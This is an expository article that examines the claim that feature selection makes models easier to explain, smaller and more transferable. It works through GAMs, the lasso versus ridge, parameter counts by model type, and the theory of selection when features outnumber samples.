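# Why Feature Selection Helps Interpretability: Ease of Explanation, Parameter Count and Transfer to New Data

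## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Feature selection is a step in building a statistical or machine-learning model in which the modeller or an algorithm keeps some of a dataset's input variables and drops the rest. A feature is an input variable, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene. Medical statisticians more often call it a "predictor" or "covariate". The number of features in a dataset is p and the number of samples is n, so a hospital table with 50 measurements on each of 2,000 patients has p = 50 and n = 2,000. Gene datasets can have far more features than samples. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes typical cancer datasets of its time, with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 gene measurements on each.

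Some reasons for dropping features are practical. Measurements cost money, and big models train slowly. Another reason has become standard in work on interpretability, and Van Ness and Udell (2024) summarise it in *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis*. They predict the time until an event such as heart failure, using records in which many patients' follow-up ends before the event happens. They write that models with fewer features are easier to explain to domain experts, need fewer parameters, and generalise more easily to new datasets. They add that when features outnumber samples, as in genomics, selection "may be necessary for an interpretable model to perform well".

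Van Ness and Udell cite nothing for the three benefits or for the remark about genomics. The only argument in the paragraph with references is that correlated features can dampen each other's apparent importance. Leaving the benefits uncited is not unusual, since most researchers in the field assume them. Saeys, Inza and Larrañaga (2007), in *A review of feature selection techniques in bioinformatics*, already called selection "an apparent need" in many applications. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) starts from the premise that a model must be sparse for humans to follow it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, considers engineers who record hundreds of sensor signals on a production line and want the handful that matter, in a form they can quickly show to domain experts.

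The claim may well be right, but it combines four claims, and evidence for one provides little support for the others. For example, a model can be small but hard for a doctor to understand, or easy to follow but inaccurate on data from another hospital.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Van Ness and Udell's claim is about glass-box models, whose own structure shows how each feature affects the prediction. The alternative is to train whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with a separate method such as SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. These explanations are approximations, and Koike warns that they can differ substantially from what the model does. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, point out that restricting a model's form, as glass-box models do, can lower its accuracy, and they recommend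 such models mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple.

For data in tables, the usual glass-box model is the generalised additive model, or GAM. It adds up one curve per feature:

$$g(\hat{y}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, called its shape function. The function $g$ only converts between scales; for a yes-or-no outcome, it turns a probability into log-odds. If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

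A model of disease risk with three features (age, blood pressure and body mass index) has three curves, which fit on one page. In an invented example, the baseline is −2.0, and one patient's values on the curves are +0.8 for age, +0.5 for blood pressure and −0.1 for body mass index. The sum is −0.8, which converts to a risk of 31%. A doctor can see that age raised this patient's risk most, and can work out the prediction for a lower blood pressure by reading another point off the same curve. How well a person can work out what a model will predict for a given case is called simulatability. It is only one part of what "easy to explain" might mean, but an experimenter can score it.

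Many GAMs also include surfaces for pairs of features, such as age and blood pressure. Three features form only three pairs, but a thousand form about 500,000, which is one reason people who favor GAMs also favor short feature lists.

A model with few curves can still be hard to read. Koike argues that the shapes learned by popular GAM methods are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot interpret them or check them against domain knowledge. Reducing the model to five features would not fix the irregular shapes that remain. Koike's remedy is to force every surface into a single smooth hill or valley.

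### What counts as selection

Feature selection produces sparse models, meaning models in which most features have no effect on the prediction. People easily confuse feature selection with several other techniques that also give the modeller something short to look at.

Feature extraction replaces the original features with new ones computed from them. Principal component analysis, the best-known method, builds weighted sums of the originals that capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Ten components computed from 20,000 genes look like a short model, but each component is a mixture of all 20,000. The laboratory must still measure every gene, and the recipe for the ten mixtures contains 200,000 weights. Kang, Coates and colleagues (2019), in *Genomics models in radiotherapy*, list "unclear interpretability" as the drawback of such methods. Guyon and Elisseeff mostly treat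 the choice as one of cost: if nobody minds making and storing all the measurements, a modeller should consider extraction as well. (Readers of their paper should know that they often keep "variable" for a raw input and "feature" for a constructed one. Van Ness and Udell call the raw inputs features.)

Shrinking weights is a subtler case. Many regression methods add a penalty for large weights, to stop the model from chasing noise. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights; the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. A single feature is enough to show the difference. Say that its weight without any penalty would be $b$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. Ridge picks the $w$ that minimises

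$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2,$$

which is $w = b/(1+\lambda)$. That is closer to zero than $b$ but never at zero, unless $b$ was zero to begin with. The lasso minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-b)^2 + \lambda |w|,$$

and its answer is $b$ moved towards zero by the amount $\lambda$, stopping at exactly zero if $|b| \le \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.2 under ridge and 0 under the lasso. The ridge model still needs that measurement from every patient, and the lasso model has dropped it. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, accordingly credit the lasso with selecting variables, along with the elastic net, which combines both penalties. They do not credit ridge with it.

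Software can draw a chart of the "top ten features" for almost any model, including models that do not select features. Kang and colleagues point out that a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, gives every variable an importance score but in general does not select any. The features below the chart's cut-off still affect the prediction. If a model uses 2,000 features and the chart displays ten, a doctor who understands the chart understands part of the model but cannot tell from the chart how large that part is.

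Of these techniques, only selection makes the model itself smaller, in the sense that its users have fewer features to measure and fewer effects to understand.

### How algorithms select

Guyon and Elisseeff divide selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

A filter scores the features before any model is trained, for instance by how strongly each one correlates with the outcome, and keeps those with the highest scores. Filters are fast, and Guyon and Elisseeff think that a modeller with very few samples may have to fall back on them. But a filter that scores one feature at a time can discard features that are useful only in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff construct an example in which two classes are arranged on a plane like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The two coordinates together separate the classes well, but neither separates them at all on its own,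 so such a filter would discard both.

A wrapper trains the model on one subset of the features, measures its accuracy on held-out data, then changes the subset and repeats. Trying every subset is impractical because p features have $2^p$ subsets, which is more than a billion at p = 30. Wrappers therefore usually add the most helpful feature or remove the least helpful one at each step.

An embedded method selects while it trains. The lasso does this, and so does DyS, the model that Van Ness and Udell propose. DyS is a GAM in which a gate, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each curve. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the gates, and the penalty drives many gates to exactly zero, at which point the feature is out of the model. (On hospital data with 2,410 features DyS kept between 45 and 65, at almost no cost in accuracy.)

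Different methods can select different features from the same data, and one method can select different features from two halves of the same data. Selection stability is how consistently a method selects the same features when the training data is resampled. Murdoch and colleagues hold that nobody should interpret a sparse model's coefficients if small changes to the data change the selected set. A domain expert may find a list of eight genes clear and still learn very little from it if a slightly different group of patients would have produced eight others.

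### Three aims that pull apart

Whether a feature selection is good depends on its purpose. Libbrecht and Noble distinguish three aims in a 2015 review of machine learning in genetics, which Kang and colleagues summarise. A researcher may want a small set of features that still predicts well, say for a cheap clinical test. Another may want to understand the biology, and so need to know which genes are really involved. A third may want only accuracy, and use selection to remove features that contribute only noise. Libbrecht and Noble remark that achieving all three aims at once is usually very difficult.

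For example, suppose two genes carry the same signal about a disease, each with its own independent measurement noise. The cheap test needs only one of them, but the biologist wants to know about both. The modeller who cares only about accuracy also wants both, because averaging two equally noisy readings cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Guyon and Elisseeff use this calculation to show that features that look redundant can still help. Now add a third gene with a real but very weak link to the disease. It belongs on the biologist's list, but with 80 patients the model would probably predict better without it, because the estimate of its effect would be mostly noise.

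Guyon and Elisseeff state that picking the most relevant variables is usually not the best way to build a predictor, and that a set that predicts well may leave out many relevant variables. So a gene signature, a short list of genes whose combined activity predicts a diagnosis or an outcome, can predict well without being a list of the genes that cause the disease. People who present such a signature to domain experts as an explanation are often treating genes chosen for prediction as if they were the genes that cause the disease.

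The claim about genomics is mainly about accuracy. With so many features and so few samples, models tend to overfit, doing very well on their training data and badly on anything else. *Obscured-ensemble models for genomic prediction*, which uses tens of thousands of genetic features and hundreds or a few thousand samples, says that selection can mitigate overfitting. This is a weaker claim than saying selection is necessary. Ridge regression also mitigates overfitting, and it keeps every feature.

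### Two meanings of "new data"

"Easier to generalize to new datasets" is the vaguest phrase in the claim. New data can come from the same source, such as next month's patients at the same clinic, or from a different one, such as a hospital in another country with older patients and different equipment. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) calls success on the same source "reproducibility" and success on a different source "transferability". Efthimiou and colleagues call the latter "transportability" and use "generalisability" for both, which is probably why the two are confused.

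Data can differ greatly between sources. Alpers and Westphal use data from a trial that recruited 19,435 patients with suspected stroke in 36 countries. Overall, 9.2% of patients died within 14 days, the outcome of interest, but the rate in the middle half of the countries ranged from 4.9% to 9.7%. Such a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift. Testing the model on a country left out of training exposes the shift, whereas testing it on a random fifth of all patients hides the shift because every country then appears in both the training and test data.

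External validation means testing a finished model on people, places or times other than those it was built on. Alpers and Westphal report, citing earlier reviews, that fewer than half of new clinical prediction models are ever tested this way, and that performance is generally lower when they are. Van Ness and Udell held back a fifth of each dataset for testing, and their heart-failure patients all came from one hospital network. Their results therefore bear on reproducibility but don't show whether the models would transfer.

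The same set of features need not be best for both. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) defines the goal as a subset with a low average error across several environments and little variation in error between them. Suppose one subset gives 10% error in each of two hospitals, and another gives 4% in the first and 14% in the second. The second subset has the lower average error, 9% against 10%, but the first is safer to take to a third hospital. This comparison does not depend on how many features each subset contains. Efthimiou and colleagues likewise address which features to keep, advising modellers to prioritise predictors with a proven or suspected causal link to the outcome because these may generalise better.

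"Easier to generalize" can also mean simply that other hospitals are able to run the model. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, of which 44 included predictors that primary care or a standard hospital was unlikely to measure. A shorter list of predictors gives fewer chances for this problem, but a single uncommon blood test is enough to cause it.

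### What could test each part

The parameter count is easy to check because it can be calculated from the model's formula, without any data. Ease of explanation depends on people, so testing it requires studying them rather than comparing accuracy scores. Researchers can run experiments in which participants try to follow models with few features and with many, or interview clinicians about what they want from a model's inputs.

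To test the claim that selection is necessary when p exceeds n, we can use mathematics to show what goes wrong in a model without it. Computer experiments can test whether selection is the best remedy by comparing it with alternatives such as ridge on the same data. They often score models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Re-analyses of gene data can check whether the same genes are selected again in other patients.

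Testing whether feature selection improves transfer requires both external validation and a comparison with the full model. If a ten-feature model does well at a second hospital, that isn't evidence that dropping forty features helped unless someone also tested the fifty-feature version on the same patients.

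## Theory: how many parameters each feature adds

A parameter is a number learned in training, such as a weight in a regression. Each feature normally adds at least one parameter to a model, so selecting fewer features almost always reduces the number of parameters. The size of the reduction depends on the type of model. Going from 2,410 features to ten removes 2,400 parameters from a linear regression, but more than three billion from an additive model that has a small neural network for every feature and every pair of features.

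### Counting by type of model

A linear or logistic regression has one weight for each of its p features plus a baseline, which makes p + 1 parameters. A GAM needs more because it has a curve for each feature. Each curve is traditionally a weighted sum of k fixed shapes, called basis functions, and training sets the weights. The GAM therefore has kp parameters, ignoring the baseline.

DyS is a neural additive model, meaning a GAM in which a separate small neural network produces each curve. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output. Each unit has a weight for every incoming connection and one extra constant, so the layers have

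$$(1 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 1 + 1) = 64 + 1{,}056 + 33 = 1{,}153$$

parameters. This is on the small side. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, count 6,401 per feature for the network sizes that worked best in most of their experiments. The networks in DyS are 32 units wide but have 100 outputs, one for each point in time at which the model predicts survival. With two hidden layers that comes to 4,420 per feature.

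The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features, since p features form p(p − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair also needs more weights than a single feature, because its effect is a surface instead of a curve. A curve built from ten basis functions has 10 weights, while a surface built from the same ten functions for each feature has 10 × 10 = 100.

A dense network, the usual black box, connects every feature to every unit in its first layer. With p features, that layer has p times as many weights as units. The number of weights in later layers does not depend on p.

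The table applies these formulas to models that use all 2,410 features in Van Ness and Udell's heart-failure data, and to models that keep only 50 or 10 of them. The additive rows leave out the baseline, and the last row leaves out the constants.

| Model | Parameters | 2,410 features | 50 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | p + 1 | 2,411 | 51 | 11 |
| GAM, 10 basis functions per feature | 10p | 24,100 | 500 | 100 |
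| Neural additive, 32-unit networks | 1,153p | 2,778,730 | 57,650 | 11,530 |
| Linear with all pairs | 1 + p + p(p − 1)/2 | 2,905,256 | 1,276 | 56 |
| Neural additive with all pairs | 1,153p + 1,185p(p − 1)/2 | 3.44 billion | 1,509,275 | 64,855 |
| Dense network, first layer of 32 units | 32p | 77,120 | 1,600 | 320 |

The dense network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, has about 78,000 parameters, roughly 35 times fewer than the neural additive model with the same features. But the additive model is the one a doctor can read, because the doctor looks only at its curves and not at the weights that produce them. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to interpretability when comparing models of different types. It is more useful within one type, where fewer parameters usually mean fewer curves.

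### Curves first, then pairs

The 2,410 features form 2,902,845 pairs, while 50 features form 1,225 and ten form 45. Models that include every pair become impractical long before the number of features reaches the thousands. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that a neural additive model with all pairs of 500 features has 849.8 million parameters. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, they could not run such models on more than about 100 features.

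The standard answer is to include only a few pairs, which then have to be found. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, fit the single-feature curves first and then look for pairs in the residuals, the part of the outcome that the curves fail to explain. Their deliberately crude test cuts each feature's range at one point, which divides the cases into four groups, and uses the average residual in each group as its prediction. A pair's score is how well these predictions fit the residuals with the best choice of cuts. The test is very fast, but it still has to run on every pair, and Lou and colleagues limit their method to thousands of features.

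Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues (2023), in *GRAND-SLAMIN' Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, use a similar screen. They fit a small decision tree to each pair and keep the pairs whose trees predict best, for example 10,000 out of 100,000. The screen made training three to five times faster and cut memory use tenfold, with no loss of accuracy. But Van Ness and Udell estimated that fitting a tree to every pair would take over 100 hours on their training data, which covered 537,836 patients. Each tree would take only about an eighth of a second, so a faster tree would not help much with so many pairs to fit.

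DyS therefore drops features before it considers any pairs:

1. Train only the single-feature curves, and drop those whose gates close.
2. Freeze the curves that remain.
3. List the pairs in which both features survived.
4. Train surfaces for those pairs, with gates that can close in turn.

If 50 features remain, step 3 lists 1,225 pairs. Even the tree screen, at an eighth of a second per pair, would take less than three minutes. Van Ness and Udell report that DyS can fit a dataset with 2,000 features and 500,000 samples in less than an hour on one graphics processor.

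Statisticians used a rule like step 3 well before neural additive models. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (2012) calls it well-established practice to admit a pair only if both of its features are in the model on their own, a condition known as strong hierarchy. Weak hierarchy requires only one of the two. When 50 of 2,410 features are kept, weak hierarchy allows 119,225 candidate pairs, and nearly all would bring a dropped feature back into the model.

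Another reason to freeze the curves in step 2 is that, if curves and surfaces train together, a surface for age and blood pressure can absorb part of the effect of age alone, so the age curve understates that effect. Van Ness and Udell (2025) use the same order of fitting in *dnamite*, a software package for neural additive models, and point out that the curves then stay the same whether or not the modeller adds feature pairs.

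To test how much accuracy the shortcut loses, Van Ness and Udell compared DyS fitted in two stages with a version that trained everything at once. On four benchmark datasets, the two-stage AUC was never more than 0.005 lower, which is good evidence that freezing the curves does little harm. However, these datasets all had fewer than 100 features, and DyS dropped no features in this experiment, so it didn't measure the harm from ignoring pairs that involve dropped features.

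That harm is real in at least some cases. In Guyon and Elisseeff's chessboard example, each coordinate is useless alone, so both would be gone before anyone looked at the pair. Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, work out when this happens. Suppose the outcome depends on the product $x_1 x_2$ of two independent features. Averaged over $x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ is

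$$E[x_1 x_2 \mid x_1] = x_1 \, E[x_2].$$

If the mean of $x_2$ is 0.5, the curve for $x_1$ has a slope of 0.5 and selection can keep $x_1$, but if the mean is exactly zero, the curve is flat and selection drops $x_1$. Hung and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect of its own only when its effects cancel exactly in this way. They argue that exact cancellation is rare because real features are correlated and seldom perfectly symmetric.

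The theorem is about whether a trace exists, but a modeller needs one large enough to detect. A mean of 0.01 leaves a slope of 0.01. A few hundred noisy samples would probably not reveal a slope that small, and a penalty on the gates would tend to remove it. A modeller with 2,410 features may have no practical alternative to taking this risk, which is greatest in fields where people expect features to matter mainly in combination.

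### Four costs, and remedies that lower only some of them

People who want fewer parameters usually want to reduce storage, the work of training the model, the work of reading its curves, or the number of measurements to collect for each new case. Dropping features can reduce all four, but other ways of cutting parameters leave some of them unchanged.

Sharing basis functions reduces the number of parameters each feature adds. In the neural basis model that Radenovic and colleagues propose, a single network with 62,820 parameters produces 100 basis functions, and each feature's curve is a weighted sum of them. An extra feature then adds about 100 parameters, compared with 6,402 in their neural additive model. For 2,410 features, the total falls from 15.4 million parameters to about 306,000. To make the neural additive model that small by feature selection, a modeller could keep only 47 features.

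But the shared version still has 2,410 curves to read, and its users still need all 2,410 features for every patient. Training time improves only partly. In Radenovic and colleagues' tests, the shared model processed data four to seven times faster when it had no pairs. With pairs, sharing saves storage but not computation. At 500 features, Kishimoto and colleagues count 25 million parameters for the shared model, against 849.8 million without sharing, but the shared model needs 9.7 billion multiplications for a single prediction. That is about eleven times as many as the unshared model needs, because the shared network is larger and must run on every pair. Radenovic and colleagues expect to need feature selection beyond about 10,000 features when most of the values are non-zero.

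Sharing basis functions also helps the reader by making the curves steadier. Radenovic and colleagues trained each model 100 times on housing data with eight features, changing only the random starting point, and the curves varied about five times less when the features shared basis functions. The shared model was the larger of the two on this dataset, with 65,000 parameters against 54,000, so the steadier curves must have come from the sharing itself. Radenovic and colleagues instead blame the instability of neural additive models on their excess parameters.

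Factorization machines apply a related idea to linear models with pairwise interactions. Nemati, Huang and Xu (2025) explain in *LIT-LVM* that these models give each feature a short list of numbers and calculate the weight of a pair from the two features' lists. With ten numbers per feature, 24,100 parameters replace 2.9 million separate pair weights, but there are still 2.9 million interactions to inspect.

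The most extreme reduction comes from *Diet Networks* (Romero, Carrier and colleagues, 2016), which works with genetic variants, places in the genome where people differ. Each variant is a feature whose value is the number of copies of the mutation a person carries (0, 1 or 2). A dense network with 300,000 variants and 100 units in its first layer has 30 million weights in that layer. *Diet Networks* describes each variant by a list of numbers and trains a second network to turn that list into the variant's 100 weights, instead of training those weights directly. If each list has 500 numbers and the second network is a single layer, only 500 × 100 = 50,000 weights need training, however many variants there are.

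They tested the method on 3,450 people from 26 populations, using 315,345 variants to predict which population each person came from. The ordinary network had 31.5 million parameters in its first layer and misclassified 8.31% of people. The smallest version described each variant by how common 0, 1 and 2 copies were in each population, which takes 78 numbers. It had 7,900 parameters and misclassified 7.88%. When both networks also had to reconstruct their own input, the ordinary one had 63 million parameters and an error of 7.76%, against 15,800 and 7.44%. These differences in error are small next to the variation between test splits, and some other descriptions did slightly worse than the ordinary network. The safe reading is that a 4,000-fold cut in trained parameters cost no accuracy. (Whether fewer parameters generally improve predictions on new data is a separate question.)

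The model still uses every feature, so a laboratory must still read all 315,345 variants for each new person, and the network is no easier to follow than before. The saving in storage is also smaller than it looks. Prediction still requires the first layer's 31.5 million weights, so someone has to store either those weights or the 24.6 million numbers in the descriptions that generate them. The descriptions do not count as parameters because Romero and colleagues calculate them from the data instead of training them. A later method, *Weight Predictor Network with Feature Selection for Small Sample Tabular Biomedical Data* (2022), adds another small network that scores the importance of each feature.

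Selection adds parameters during training. DyS adds only one per gate, but it must train a curve for every feature before it can drop any. Ibrahim and colleagues make training up to ten times faster by removing a component from the calculation as soon as its gate reaches zero. The method of Kishimoto and colleagues adds more parameters. It fixes the number of curves in advance and gives each curve a trainable score for every feature in the dataset. These scores determine which feature the curve will use. With 2,410 features, 500 curves and shared basis functions, their formula gives 1.3 million parameters during training, compared with about 305,000 without selection. The scores can be discarded after training, which leaves about 114,000 parameters.

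At 500 features, selection cut Ibrahim and colleagues' model with all pairs from 849.8 million parameters to 7.5 million. But the smaller model had room for 500 pairs and 500 curves, enough for every feature. The saving came from dropping pairs, so users might still have to supply every feature. Strong hierarchy does better at reducing the number of features needed, and Ibrahim and colleagues list lower data-collection costs among its advantages.

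Two models with the same number of features can need different numbers of measurements. In the heart-failure data, Van Ness and Udell turned each continuous measurement, such as a blood test, into six features: the latest value, the mean, the minimum, the maximum, the standard deviation and the number of readings. Fifty such features could come from fifty measurements or from only nine. The hospital can skip a blood test only if selection drops all six of that test's features.

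## Theory: why a readable model fails when features outnumber samples

When features outnumber samples, a linear model can usually fit its training data perfectly in infinitely many ways. These fits differ in which features matter, and even in whether a given feature raises or lowers the prediction. A doctor who reads the weights of one such fit therefore learns little about the disease, even if the software displays them clearly.

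Two samples with three features are enough to show the problem. One sample has the feature values (1, 0, 1), the other has (0, 1, 1), and both have the outcome 1. A linear model without a baseline fits them if

$$w_1 + w_3 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

The third weight can be any number $t$, but the other two must then both equal $1 - t$, so every weight vector $(1-t,\ 1-t,\ t)$ fits perfectly. The table gives three of these vectors and their predictions for a new case, (1, 1, 0).

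| t | Weights | What a reader would conclude | Prediction for (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | The third feature is irrelevant | 2 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | Only the third feature matters | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, −1, 2) | The first two features are harmful | −2 |

In both training samples, the third feature equals the sum of the first two. All the models agree on any new case that follows this pattern. For example, they all predict 1 for (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is halfway between the two samples. They disagree on (1, 1, 0) because it breaks the pattern, and the training data doesn't show what happens then.

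Outside knowledge may narrow the choice of model. If a doctor knows that none of the three features is harmful, $t$ must lie between 0 and 1, which still leaves infinitely many models. A third sample would determine $t$. For example, if a patient with values (1, 1, 0) has the outcome 2, then $t = 0$.

Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the weights changes no prediction on the training samples. More generally, with p features and n samples, there are at least p − n independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting those predictions. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) analyse leukaemia data with 7,129 genes and 38 training samples, which leaves at least 7,091 such directions.

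In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Ryan Tibshirani (2012) points out that when features outnumber samples, there is always a feature with a positive weight in one exact fit and a negative weight in another. He concludes that the weights are "generally impossible to interpret". Van Ness and Udell require an interpretable model to describe how changing each feature affects the outcome, and an unrestricted linear model cannot do that in this case.

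Fitting a curve to each feature makes the shortage of samples worse, because each curve needs several coefficients. With 500 patients, a GAM with ten basis functions per feature has as many coefficients as patients at about 50 features, and it runs into the same trouble unless a penalty keeps the curves smooth. Van Ness and Udell's heart-failure data are far from this point, with more than 200 training patients per feature, so their remark about genomics has to rest on theory or on other people's data.

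### How a penalty chooses one model

A penalty on large weights is a way to choose among the exact fits. In the example, the sum of squared weights is

$$2(1-t)^2 + t^2,$$

which is smallest at $t = 2/3$, giving the weights (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The sum of absolute weights is

$$2|1-t| + |t|,$$

which is smallest at $t = 1$, giving (0, 0, 1). Ridge regression approaches the first answer as its penalty becomes very weak, and the lasso approaches the second. According to ridge all three features matter; according to the lasso only one does. For the new case (1, 1, 0), ridge predicts 2/3 and the lasso predicts 0. The data favor neither, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of penalty.

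With a penalty of ordinary strength, the lasso accepts some error on the training data in exchange for smaller weights. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij} w_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |w_j|,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in sample $i$. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the example's weights become (0, 0, 0.9). Both training predictions are then 0.9 instead of 1, and the first two features are still out of the model.

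*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996), which introduced the lasso, explains geometrically why it sets some weights to exactly zero. The lasso limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. With two features, the weights within this limit form a square whose corners lie on the axes, where one weight is zero. Weights that fit the data equally well form ellipses around the best fit. The lasso chooses the point where a growing ellipse first touches the square, which is often a corner. Ridge regression replaces the square with a circle, which has no corners, so the ellipse rarely touches it where a weight is exactly zero.

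With three features, the square becomes an octahedron with six corners, each on an axis. The exact fits in the example form a straight line. If the octahedron starts small and grows, it first touches this line at the corner (0, 0, 1). A growing sphere first touches the line at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), where no weight is zero.

The lasso usually has a single solution. Ryan Tibshirani shows that if the features vary continuously, the solution is unique with probability one, whatever the number of features and samples. When features outnumber samples, that solution has at most as many non-zero weights as there are samples. The uniqueness guarantee does not cover features with only a few possible values, such as genetic variants. In Tibshirani's example with five samples and ten features, two algorithms solved the same lasso problem correctly, but one gave the fourth feature a weight of 0.497 and the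 other dropped it.

Such ties are less harmful than those in unrestricted regression. Two solutions at the same $\lambda$ always make the same predictions on the training samples, and they never give a feature opposite signs. Tibshirani also shows how to calculate the range of each weight over all the solutions. If a feature's range excludes zero, every solution keeps that feature. A modeller working with genetic variants could report these ranges alongside the selected features.

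### When the lasso finds the true features

Even when the lasso has a unique solution, it can select the wrong features. Statisticians assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of s of the p features, plus noise, and study when the lasso selects those s.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, find that the answer depends on how well the true features can imitate the irrelevant ones. Take an irrelevant feature and predict it from the true features by linear regression. Multiply each coefficient by the sign of that true feature's weight in the real model, and add up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. In symbols,

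$$\left|\, C_{21}\, C_{11}^{-1}\, \mathrm{sign}(\beta_1) \,\right| < 1,$$

where $C_{11}$ holds the correlations among the true features, $C_{21}$ holds the correlations between irrelevant and true features, and $\beta_1$ is the list of true weights. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition. For a fixed number of features, they prove that the lasso cannot reliably find the true features and their signs without it, even with unlimited samples. If the totals stay below 1 by some margin, the lasso succeeds as the number of samples grows.

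In the example with two samples, suppose that the first two features are the true ones, each with a weight of 1. The third feature is their sum, so predicting it from them gives coefficients of 1 and 1, which total 2. The condition fails, and the lasso wrongly selects the third feature. Now suppose that only the third feature is true. Predicting either of the others from it gives a coefficient of 1/2, so the condition holds and the lasso selects the right feature.

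More samples do not cure a failure of this kind. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 samples of two independent true features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an irrelevant one:

$$x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{noise}.$$

With true weights of 2 and 3, the total is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. The lasso selected $x_3$ before either true feature and never dropped it at any penalty strength. With true weights of −2 and 3, the total is zero, and the lasso dropped $x_3$ at a suitable penalty. The lasso penalizes the total absolute size of the weights, so it favors a weight of 1 on $x_3$ over weights of 2/3 on both true features, which total 4/3 and give nearly the same predictions. If the two true effects have opposite signs, $x_3$ cannot replace both features.

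We cannot easily tell how often real data meet the condition, because checking it requires knowing the true features. Zhao and Yu prove that it holds if every correlation between features is below 1/(2s − 1), where s is the number of true features. For ten true features, the limit is about 0.05, which no gene dataset is likely to satisfy. But this limit is much stricter than the condition itself. For example, if the features have a natural order and their correlations shrink geometrically with distance, the condition holds for any number of true features.

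Zhao and Yu also generated random correlation matrices and counted how many met the condition. With 32 features, four of them true, 83.1% did. With 256 features, 19.5% did when 32 were true, and none did when 64 were. Measuring p unrelated features on p samples would produce matrices like these, so every failure came from chance correlations. Real features are also correlated for reasons other than chance. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, a 2012 paper, calls the condition "always rather strong", but agrees that the lasso essentially needs it to select exactly the true features.

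Chance correlations shrink as samples accumulate, and Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, calculates how many samples are enough. In the ideal case, in which the features are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the lasso finds exactly the true features with high probability if

$$n > 2s\log(p-s) + s + 1,$$

and almost certainly fails below that number. The result is for very large problems, but in Wainwright's simulations with 128 to 512 features the success rate already rose steeply around the threshold.

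| Candidate features | True features | Samples needed, about |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 210 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 220 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 420 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 41,200 |

Doubling the number of candidate genes raises the number of samples the lasso needs by only about 14, whereas doubling the number of true genes doubles it. A large p is therefore not a serious obstacle for the lasso if few enough genes matter. If a tenth of the genes matter, however, the lasso needs about 41,200 samples, more than the 20,000 with which ordinary regression already has a unique solution.

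Many gene datasets fall well short of these numbers. With 54,675 features, two true features need 47 samples and three need 70, so 57 samples are enough for two but not for three. The 38 leukaemia samples are just short of the number needed for two true genes. Zou and Hastie's method selected 45 genes from those samples and then classified all 34 test patients correctly. The theory is no reason to doubt those predictions, but it implies that 38 samples are far too few to expect the 45 selected genes to be exactly the ones that matter.

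When features are correlated, Wainwright's guarantee requires more samples, and how many more depends on the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds. If the largest total is 0.5 instead of 0, the margin halves and the required number of samples at least quadruples, to 800 or more for ten genes among 20,000.

Other methods can do better than the plain lasso. Zhao and Yu attribute its mistakes to the penalty, which shrinks the weights of the true features too much, so the lasso adds correlated irrelevant features to compensate. *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008), a review, suggests using the lasso as a filter, since under milder conditions it selects the true features along with some irrelevant ones, which a second step can remove. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) recommends dropping the small weights and refitting, or using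 the adaptive lasso, which penalises a feature less if an earlier fit gave it a large weight. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) deals with the correlations by estimating the common factors that make many features rise and fall together and adjusting for them before selection.

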